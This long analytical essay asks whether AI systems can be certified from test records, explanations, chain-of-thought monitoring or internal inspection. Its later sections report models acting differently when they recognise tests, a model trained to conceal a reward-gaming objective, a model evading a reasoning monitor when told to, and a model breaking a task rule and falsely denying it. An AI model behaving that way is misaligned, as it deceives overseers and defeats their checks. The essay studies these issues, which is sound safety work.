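A test record describes past cases, so applying it to a new case requires a reason to think that the new case is similar in the ways that matter. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with an invented colour, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before that date. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the record fits two predictions about emeralds first examined later, that they will be green and that they will be blue. Li and colleagues' bracket models had the same ambiguity, since a perfect record on familiar strings fitted both the counting rule and the nesting rule.

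Reliabilism also faces the generality problem, which is that how reliable a process is depends on how we describe it. Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 99% of all photographs, 99.5% of those taken by day and 70% of those taken at night. All three figures are correct, but only the last is useful to someone who drives at night. To choose the right figure, the driver has to know that light affects the detector's accuracy.

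Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that reliability varies between institutions, citing Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Their formal definition doesn't show which hospital's record would apply to a third. Under that definition, a system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy if its earlier trustworthy results came from a reliable process than if they came from an unreliable one by luck. This comparison gives neither a limit on error nor the conditions under which a limit would hold, so it can't serve as a certificate.

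Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the reliabilist arguments compelling but focus on the difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma draw the same distinction. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, some doctors will give antibiotics immediately and others will wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and the system's accuracy doesn't settle which of them is right.

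Doctors had a reason to trust aspirin's record that may not apply to an X-ray model. Human bodies work in much the same way everywhere, so a drug that relieves pain in one city will probably relieve it in another. But an X-ray model may have learnt the style of one hospital's markers, and there is no similar reason to expect other hospitals to use the same style.

Cinà and colleagues add that even clinical trials don't always generalise. The participants may not represent ordinary patients, and the results can quickly become outdated. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. Developers could use explanations to discard an implausible model before an expensive trial, or to decide which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's groups. Cinà and colleagues agree, however, that explanations can't replace the trial.

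### A limit on error in a new setting

Learning theory offers a way to state how similar two settings must be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that choose between two answers. Let H be a class of models that includes f, such as all networks of a certain design. Leaving aside sampling error, they proved that for an old distribution P and a new one Q,

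error(f, Q) ≤ error(f, P) + D(P, Q) + λ

The divergence D(P, Q) measures how differently models in H can behave under the two distributions. For any two models h and h′ in H, we can compare how often they disagree under P with how often they disagree under Q. D is the largest difference that any pair produces:

D(P, Q) = max |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)| over all h and h′ in H

The joint error λ is the lowest total error that a single model in H can achieve in the two settings:

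λ = min [error(h, P) + error(h, Q)] over all h in H

If f has an error of 2% under P, the divergence is 15% and the joint error is 3%, then the error under Q is at most 20%.

The proof compares f with the model h* that has the lowest joint error. Suppose h* is wrong on 1% of cases under P and 2% under Q. Since f is wrong on 2% of cases under P, f and h* can disagree on at most 3% of cases there. Their disagreement rate can be at most 15 percentage points higher under Q, or 18%. When f is wrong under Q, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so f's error there is at most 2% + 18% = 20%.

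A tester can estimate D without knowing the right answers in the new setting. If two models disagree on 25% of the old inputs and 40% of the new ones, D is at least 15%. Computing D exactly requires finding the pair of models with the largest difference, which is computationally intractable for most useful classes of models. Testers therefore use approximations, and a search that misses that pair makes the limit look lower than it is.

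The guarantee also needs a lot of data. If the tester has m unlabelled examples from each setting, Ben-David and colleagues add the following term to the limit, where d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how complicated the patterns are that its models can fit, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong:

4 · √[(2d · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

With d = 10, δ = 5% and 10,000 examples from each setting, this term is 57%, which would raise the limit in the example from 20% to 77%. Lowering the term to 1% would take about 60 million examples from each setting. Large neural networks would need even more because their VC dimensions are much higher.

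More data of the same kind would not help a tester estimate λ, because λ includes an error under Q, and measuring that error requires correct answers from the new setting. A tester who had enough of these answers to estimate λ could use them to measure the error of f directly. Ben-David and colleagues instead assume that some model works well in both settings. This assumption is reasonable for a spam filter applied to a new user's email, since people mostly agree about what spam is.

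If the assumption is wrong, the unlabelled data may not show it. In an extreme case, the inputs are the same in both settings but every right answer is reversed. The divergence is then zero, and a tester who assumed a λ of 3% would calculate a limit of 2% + 0% + 3% = 5%, but the model's actual error would be 98%. The true λ is 100%, because any model that is right about an input in one setting is wrong about it in the other.

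### What unlabelled data leave open

The problem extends beyond this bound. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that a tester who lacks the right answers for the new data can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on it only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between the new inputs and their answers. This holds even if the tester knows everything about the old data, including the right answers, and everything else about the new inputs.

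Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a certain marker appears in a patient's blood. At the old hospital, 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The marker appears in 80 of these and in 180 of the 900 healthy patients. The model therefore misses 20 patients and gives 180 false alarms, an error rate of 20%. At a new hospital, the marker appears in 50% of patients instead of 26%, and nobody yet knows which patients have the disease. The model's error rate there depends on why the marker has become more common.

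| Why the marker is more common | What has not changed | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| The disease produces the marker, and more people have the disease | How often ill and healthy people have the marker | 20% |
| The marker causes the disease, and more people have the marker | The risk of disease for people with the marker and for people without it | 36% |
| A new drug produces the marker in healthy people | The number of ill people, and how often they have the marker | 44% |

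All three explanations fit the same data. The first is a label shift, the second is a covariate shift, and the third is a change in the relation between marker and disease. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell-shaped distributions, in which covariate shift and label shift imply different errors for every classifier, so a method that estimates the error correctly under one assumption must be wrong under the other. Without any assumption, the error could be anything from 0% to 100%.

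### Estimating accuracy without labels

Real shifts may be less awkward than these examples, so label-free estimates can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which uses how confident the model is in its answers. The tester picks a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs below it equals the model's error rate on them. For example, if the model is wrong on 8% of the old inputs and its confidence is below 0.7 on 8% of them, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 19% of the new inputs, the estimated error in the new setting is 19%.

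To see why this can work, suppose a bird classifier scores each picture from 0 to 10 by how clearly it shows the bird, with all values equally common. The classifier adds 3 points if the background suits the bird and subtracts 3 if the background is misleading. It is wrong when the total is negative, and its confidence depends on how far the total is from zero. With a suitable background, the total is at least 3, so the classifier is always right. With a misleading background, it is wrong whenever the clarity score is below 3, which happens in 30% of these pictures.

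If 10% of the old pictures have misleading backgrounds, the error is 3%. The method then sets its threshold at a distance of 1.5 from zero, which captures the 30% of misleading pictures with clarity between 1.5 and 4.5 and no other pictures. The number captured equals the number of errors, even though the model gets many of the captured pictures right. If 80% of the new pictures have misleading backgrounds, both the true error and the estimate rise to 24%. Garg and colleagues prove that in a simple setting like this one, the estimate stays accurate however common misleading backgrounds become.

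The estimate fails if the clarity of the pictures changes too. Suppose fog limits clarity to 4. The model is then wrong on 75% of the pictures with misleading backgrounds, but the threshold marks only 62.5% of those pictures as errors. If 80% of the pictures have misleading backgrounds, the true error is 60% and the estimate is 50%.

Garg and colleagues compared their method with several others on image and text classifiers. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. Average confidence estimates accuracy as the model's mean confidence, and disagreement estimates error as the share of inputs on which two separately trained models differ. In the last four rows, the test images come either from the same subgroups as the training images or from new ones, such as dog breeds absent from the training images.

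| Data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected anew or in other styles | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar subgroups | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
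| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate of the three in every row, but its errors were largest for new subgroups, where a tester would most need a good estimate. An average error of 18 points is too large to certify anything. The averages also don't show the worst individual cases or whether an estimate was too high or too low.

Using a model's past performance under other shifts didn't fully solve the problem. Garg and colleagues used labelled data from familiar subgroups to correct another method, which relies on the difference in the model's confidence between the old and new data. For living things in new subgroups, the correction reduced the method's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but uncorrected thresholded confidence had an error of only 10.2 points. The relation between confidence and accuracy had changed with the new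 subgroups.

These results come from classifiers available in 2022, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the estimates would be for newer models. The impossibility result, however, applies to any classifier. A label-free estimate also needs inputs from the new setting, so an operator can use it as a warning once those inputs arrive, but it can't support a certificate for settings nobody has sampled.

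### Testing at several sites

Tests on labelled data from several hospitals avoid having to guess the right answers. They can reveal large failures, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues' Covid-19 models. But success at the tested hospitals supports a claim about other hospitals only if the tested ones are representative of them.

The sample size is then the number of hospitals, not patients. Suppose a model stays within its error limit at ten hospitals, chosen at random from all those that will use it. The tester can be 95% confident only that the model will exceed the limit at no more than 26% of all the hospitals. The calculation is the same as for error-free test inputs, so lowering this figure to 1% would require the model to stay within the limit at 299 randomly chosen hospitals. Testing more patients at the same ten hospitals makes each result more precise but doesn't change the 26%.

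Random selection is also hard to arrange. Hospitals that volunteer for a study may have newer equipment or more complete records than the rest. Even a random sample covers only the period of the test, and testing every hospital in 2018 would not have shown how a model handled patients with Covid-19. Some of the shortcuts that DeGrave and colleagues suspected could also work at every tested hospital.

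### When a sound rule stops being right

Even if the auditor understands the model perfectly and the model keeps using the same rule, that rule may stop giving correct answers in a new setting, in which case the premise of validity fails.

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model, trained on hospital records of patients with pneumonia, that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. This was correct for the hospitals in the data, which usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment improved their chances. But if a hospital used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care, it might send these patients to an ordinary ward, where their risk would be higher than average without the extra treatment.

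Using the model would thus change the relation it had learnt. A test on past records would not reveal the danger, because the hospitals in those records had already treated the asthma patients aggressively. An explanation showing that asthma lowers the predicted risk could alert a doctor, but only one who knew how hospitals treat asthma. The same rule would be acceptable for predicting how many patients will die under current practice.

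To judge whether a rule will remain valid, it helps to know what causes what. A causal model describes each variable's probability given its direct causes, and multiplies these to get the probability of any combination of values:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π_i P(v_i | direct causes of v_i)

An intervention, or outside change, may alter one factor and leave the others unchanged, a property called causal invariance. Suppose smoking causes a lung disease and the disease causes a cough. If a new medicine suppresses coughing, the factor for cough given disease changes, so a model that diagnoses the disease from coughs makes more errors. The factor for disease given smoking stays the same, so a model that predicts the disease from smoking is unaffected.

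A model that uses causes as inputs can still fail under some changes. If a new treatment prevents the disease in smokers, the factor for disease given smoking changes and the second model fails. A model can also fail because it leaves out a cause. If air pollution also causes the disease, smokers will be at higher risk in a polluted city, even though smoking and pollution affect the body as before. Causal invariance supports a certificate only if someone has good reason to believe that the relevant factors stay fixed throughout S.

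### Does robustness require a causal model?

If causal knowledge helps a model cope with new settings, a model that copes with enough of them might have to contain that knowledge. Richens and Everitt prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Their agent, or decision-maker, observes some variables and makes a choice whose score depends on the state of the world. Its regret is the best possible average score minus the average score it achieves.

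The theorem concerns local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. Examples are setting a temperature to 37°C, adding two degrees to it, or reversing a yes-or-no value. A mixture of interventions applies each one with a certain probability. If an agent's regret stays small under every mixture of local interventions, someone who knows all its decisions can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as regret shrinks, and it is exact when regret is zero.

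A simplified example shows how decisions reveal causes. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly predicting whether Y is 0 or 1, but can't observe Y or X, a possible cause of Y. An experimenter sets X to 1, then leaves Y alone with probability q and otherwise sets it to 0. The agent knows the experimenter's settings. If θ is the natural probability that Y is 1 when X is 1, the probability that Y is 1 in the experiment is qθ. The best agent predicts 1 when qθ exceeds 50%.

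If the agent switches its prediction at q = 0.625, then 0.625θ = 0.5, so θ is 80%. The experimenter then sets X to 0 and repeats the process. If the agent now switches at q = 0.833, Y is naturally 1 in 60% of cases. The experimenter has therefore learnt, without observing Y, that changing X from 0 to 1 raises the probability that Y is 1 from 60% to 80%.

Several conditions limit the result:

- The agent must do well under local interventions on all the relevant variables, including hidden ones. If it copes with fewer shifts, Richens and Everitt expect that people could recover only part of the causal model.
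- The best decision must depend on the distribution. If one choice is always best, an agent can make it without knowing anything about causes.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score. This covers a diagnosis but not a decision to send a pneumonia patient to intensive care.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments, which leaves out finely balanced cases where a variable changes without affecting the average score.

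Local interventions also leave out some important kinds of shift. Richens and Everitt say that selection bias and changes in the set of variables, for example, don't fit naturally into their framework. They tell the agent which shift has occurred, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because an agent that does well without that information could ignore it and do equally well.

A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), presents a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals. It also shows that an agent concerned only with its next step can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world. So whether good performance requires a world model depends on the range of tasks and shifts.

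Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes the robustness that an auditor wants to establish, so an auditor can't use it to certify a system. It also doesn't imply that the causal model will be visible in the network's parameters. Their proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions under a huge range of interventions, which is more like extensive testing than inspection. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse: an accurate causal model contains enough information to find good decisions after a shift. But finding a causal model inside a network would not show that the network uses it to make decisions.

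The theorem does show that wide robustness requires causal knowledge, which ordinary training data may not contain. In general, such data can't reveal whether the marker causes the disease or the disease causes the marker, even with unlimited patients. Without further assumptions about how the data arose, a model trained on it alone can't reliably adapt to both covariate shift and label shift. Interventions can provide the missing information. Unlabelled data from the new setting can also provide it in some cases where the learner knows what kind of intervention took place.

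### What an explanation can add to a test

An explanation can reduce the number of assumptions that a test needs. Suppose an auditor has established that a model for heart disease uses only a patient's age group, z. Changes in scanners, record-keeping or anything else that the model ignores can't affect its predictions. If e(z) is the model's error rate in each age group, its error in the new setting is

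error(f, Q) = Σ_z Q(z) · e(z)

Suppose the model is wrong for 2% of patients under 65 and 10% of older patients. At the old hospital, 20% of patients are 65 or older, so the overall error rate is 3.6%. At the new hospital, 50% are, so the overall error rate should be 6%. The tester needs only the ages of the new hospital's patients to calculate this, because the error rates for each age group come from the old hospital.

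The calculation assumes that the model ignores everything except age on all the inputs in question, and that the error rates within each age group stay the same. A readable model or a proof can establish the first assumption, but heat maps from an audit set can't. The second could fail if the older patients at the new hospital smoked more or received better treatment, and the explanation gives no information about either.

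For the blood test, a perfect explanation would show that the diagnosis depends only on the marker. This would rule out many causes of failure, but the error could still be 20%, 36% or 44%. A doctor who knows that the disease produces the marker can rule out the second possibility. To choose between the other two, the doctor needs to know whether the disease has become more common and which drugs the new patients take. As Cinà and colleagues point out, explaining a model reveals causes in the world only if the model is causal.

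If labelled cases from the new setting are available, testing the model on them gives stronger evidence than any explanation, because the resulting limit on its error rate holds whatever rule the model uses. An explanation is more useful when outcomes will take years to arrive, or when the certificate has to cover settings that don't exist yet. In those cases, the assumption that the model's rule will remain valid has to be based on knowledge of the subject.

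An explanation can also help testers choose which cases to collect. Once they know that the diagnosis depends on the marker, they can look for drugs that raise it and recruit patients who take them. About 100 patients with confirmed diagnoses would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 44%, but distinguishing 36% from 44% would take several hundred.

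## Can a large language model be certified from its reasoning or its internals?

A doctor can list the main ways a diagnosis based on one blood marker might go wrong, but nobody can do this for a large language model, a network that learns from huge amounts of text and responds to whatever its users write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and many models also read web pages and run software during a task. Developers intend these models to handle requests nobody has thought of, so the set S in a certificate has no clear boundary.

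Besides a model's answers, auditors can examine its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering, and its internals, which are the numbers it computes to produce each token. Both come from particular runs, so auditors still have to argue that what they find holds for other runs.

### Tests that the model can recognise

The audit itself may lie outside the distribution of use. Test prompts are often tidier than real ones, or describe unusually dramatic situations, and a model can behave differently when it detects such signs. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Let t be the share of audit prompts that the model recognises as tests, m_T its rate of misbehaviour on those prompts, and m_U its rate on the rest. The audit then measures

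t · m_T + (1 − t) · m_U

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 2% of all others, and it recognises 90% of the audit prompts as tests. The audit measures a rate of 0.29%, but the rate in deployment is close to 2%, about seven times as high. A larger audit of the same kind would only measure the 0.29% more precisely.

In 2025, Anthropic reported evidence of such an effect in the system card (the testing and safety report published with a model) for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers weakened internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

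### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

A chain of thought looks like an explanation that needs no interpreting. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether it is faithful. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the data attached to the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint, and counted how often it did.

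Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. When the hint came from information the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Further training that rewarded only right answers made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

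These rates determine how much an auditor can learn from reasoning that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers depend on a hint, and the model mentions it in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. Of the 950 answers whose reasoning doesn't mention a hint, 150 (16%) still depend on one, which is only slightly below the 20% among all answers. If the model mentioned the hint in 95% of the cases that depended on it, the figure would be about 1%.

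Both models date from early 2025. Planted hints are also only one way to test faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison that also found reasoning models more faithful, though it covered only hints in which the user suggested an answer.

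A model can also improve on hint tests without improving much elsewhere. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method by Hase and Potts that raised performance by 35 percentage points on questions with hints, but by only 2 points in a more general setting. A high score on hint tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do with the influences in real users' prompts.

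### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model's reasoning can be useful to an auditor even when it is incomplete. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) propose an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning as the model works and flags signs of harmful intent. They point out that when models exploit flaws in their tests or manipulate data, their reasoning often shows it. Training for many reasoning models rewards the final answer and puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good, so the reasoning may include things the answer would leave out.

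Because such a monitor checks the reasoning on each new input, the auditor doesn't have to assume that the reasoning seen in the audit will persist. The developer instead needs evidence that the monitor will keep catching problems as inputs change.

The case for monitoring is strongest on tasks that a model can't do without writing. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards. To continue a calculation beyond the top layer, the model has to write a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step, a calculation of 1,000 dependent steps takes at least ten passes, with written tokens carrying intermediate results between them.

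The written tokens could be a code that no person understands. Korbak and colleagues think this unlikely by default, because models learn from human text and tend to use words the way people do. They expect that for sufficiently hard tasks, current models must put some of their reasoning into text that people can follow. But the text may still leave out some of the relevant reasoning, including the harmful part. Their argument also applies only to harms that require long reasoning, and they leave open whether the most serious harms do.

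On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. A monitor that reads this reasoning can catch some misbehaviour, but Korbak and colleagues warn that such monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety", because the harmful reasoning may take place entirely in the model's internal states.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what developers would need to do before they could base one on monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would have to find out which dangerous things the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and show that these can't lead to a catastrophe. They would also have to keep the reasoning readable in future models, or train another model to translate it.

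*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two scores for a model's reasoning, both of which an ordinary language model can assign. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether it includes everything needed to reach the answer. A fall in either score is a warning, but high scores are weaker evidence because a clear and complete argument can still leave out a hint that decided the answer. *Lie to Me* similarly cites research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

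A model's reasoning may also become less readable over time. Korbak and colleagues list several possible causes, including more training that rewards only results, training that directly shapes the reasoning, and new designs that let a model do more computation between tokens.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

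OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that asked the model to avoid detection, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, which suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between hard and easy tasks. But fewer flags are harder to interpret when the model is also harder to monitor, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

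Astra's design has raised a separate worry. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers repeatedly. A 100-layer network that ran through its layers four times before each token could do 400 steps between tokens instead of 100. The experts Fortune quoted feared that other companies would follow and go further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

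### A hidden objective and four teams

A model's written reasoning may leave out what matters, but auditors can look for it inside the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors would find it. The researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to discover it.

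The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. According to the study, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its odd habits, such as putting chocolate in unsuitable recipes, were ways of pursuing high scores.

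The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data all found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The game shows that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but it shows little about how often audits succeed. Even if we treat the three teams as independent trials, three successes out of three establish with 95% confidence only that the catch rate for this flaw is above about 37%. More successful teams would raise that figure, but it would still apply to only one flaw in one model.

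Access to the training data also helped the successful teams a great deal, because they could find the documents about the invented study in it. In later work by Bricken and colleagues, automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained on data without those documents. This is another example of the dependence on data that Lee and colleagues describe.

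### Turning internal states into text

A newer method produces descriptions of internal states in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with an activation h, the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one token and one layer. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns h into a short text z. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the numbers. Training adjusts both copies to make the average error as small as possible:

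L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. To score the result, the researchers compare L with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The researchers' autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

L does not require the text to be readable or true. To make it readable, the researchers first ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at given points in a text, and train both copies on these summaries. They then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from that style.

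The descriptions often contain invented details. For example, one description for a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check them by other means.

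They also gave the method to automated auditors in a version of the hidden-objective game. Auditors with an autoencoder identified the root cause even without access to the training data. Some descriptions mentioned the invented Oxford study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" This is an advantage over heat maps, which cannot reveal anything about a cue missing from the audited inputs.

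The result depended on which layer the auditors examined. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network revealed the link to reward models. One trained two-thirds of the way through revealed some of the individual biases but not that link, so auditors who had examined only the later layer would have missed the objective. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work on the same model had found the relevant feature there. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not have that information.

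### What developers report from internal inspection

Developers now use such methods before they release a model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Natural language autoencoders showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, therefore looked for faulty training examples and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.

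In another test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A second method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, confirmed that the model had computed 491 in advance.

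The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a more worrying case. The instructions for a programming task prohibited macros, a kind of shortcut in code. The model used one anyway and added a line saying it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the autoencoder's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and marked the response if any description referred to a test. They marked more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model's own text never mentioned a test. In a comparison set of 50 real programming sessions, they marked two, both about designing tests.

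Nobody can directly observe whether the model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers checked the measure indirectly. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, and measured awareness stayed the same or fell in every case. When they strengthened or weakened internal signals associated with testing, measured awareness rose or fell as expected. They conclude that researchers can use the measure to compare evaluations, but not to determine how strongly a model represents a situation as a test.

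The measure also misses clear cases. One evaluation tests whether the model resorts to blackmail when it discovers that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. In this evaluation, the autoencoder marked fewer responses than the model's own text did. One reason is that the measure reads only a random sample of tokens. If the relevant state appears at ten tokens in a response of 5,000, a sample of 50 misses all ten about 90% of the time. Reading every token would take a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each one it describes. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues call this impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

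Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 include internal inspection mainly for questions that have no known answer, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic hedges most of these findings because it is hard to know how far to trust the tools. The findings are reasons to investigate or correct a model, and developers present them as one part of a wider assessment.

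### Does a good reconstruction explain the output?

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training of these autoencoders rewards the wrong thing. Their example is a description that lists apologetic words to which an internal state responds and also claims that the state is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the state's numbers. If so, the claim about the decision could be missing or false without changing the reconstruction score. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the text identifies the state, but not that it correctly describes what the state does.

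They contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have shown that the researchers' explanation was wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some tests of this kind. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another test, the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. After the researchers changed "reward"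 to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

Šekrst and Geld reply that these experiments show a causal connection between the state and the output, but don't show that the state is a belief about rewards. It could instead be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. They raise the same doubt about evaluation awareness. A state that responds to artificial-looking prompts would pass all the researchers' checks, whether or not it represents being tested.

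The objection is right about the reconstruction score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that the score proves a description true. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was less careful, with the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The objection is weaker against a description that has passed an experimental test. Even if an auditor can't decide whether a state is a belief, it may be enough to know that changing the state changes the behaviour.

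The usual advice is to treat a description as a hypothesis and check it independently, but this is hardest to do in the cases that matter most. Šekrst and Geld point out that a model in ordinary use has no planted objective to check a description against. They suggest that developers separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that claims what that state does, and mark the second part as a hypothesis until an experiment supports it. They also want developers to publish the rate of false claims where claims can be checked, as a minimum estimate of the error rate where they can't.

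### Planted flaws and natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether internal inspection helps with behaviour that nobody planted. They collected unexpected responses that language models gave to mostly real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a line of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although "max" did not set the maximum. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses.

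They turned these experiments into a prediction test. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15. Opus 4.8 predicted from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read internal states: natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders, or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations).

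None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models examined. This held with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after attempts to find better settings for the tools. The finding is more credible because several of the researchers had helped develop the tools.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The natural language autoencoder's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. This gives some experimental support to Šekrst and Geld's argument, since a description can name the right concepts without explaining how the output arose.

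The same kinds of tool had clearly helped auditors find planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves unusual content in a model's internal states, which stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. In one auditing game, auditors could find a model's secret word by looking for concepts that were active in the model but absent from the conversation. A natural error usually has an ordinary cause in the prompt, such as the word "max", so nothing stands out.

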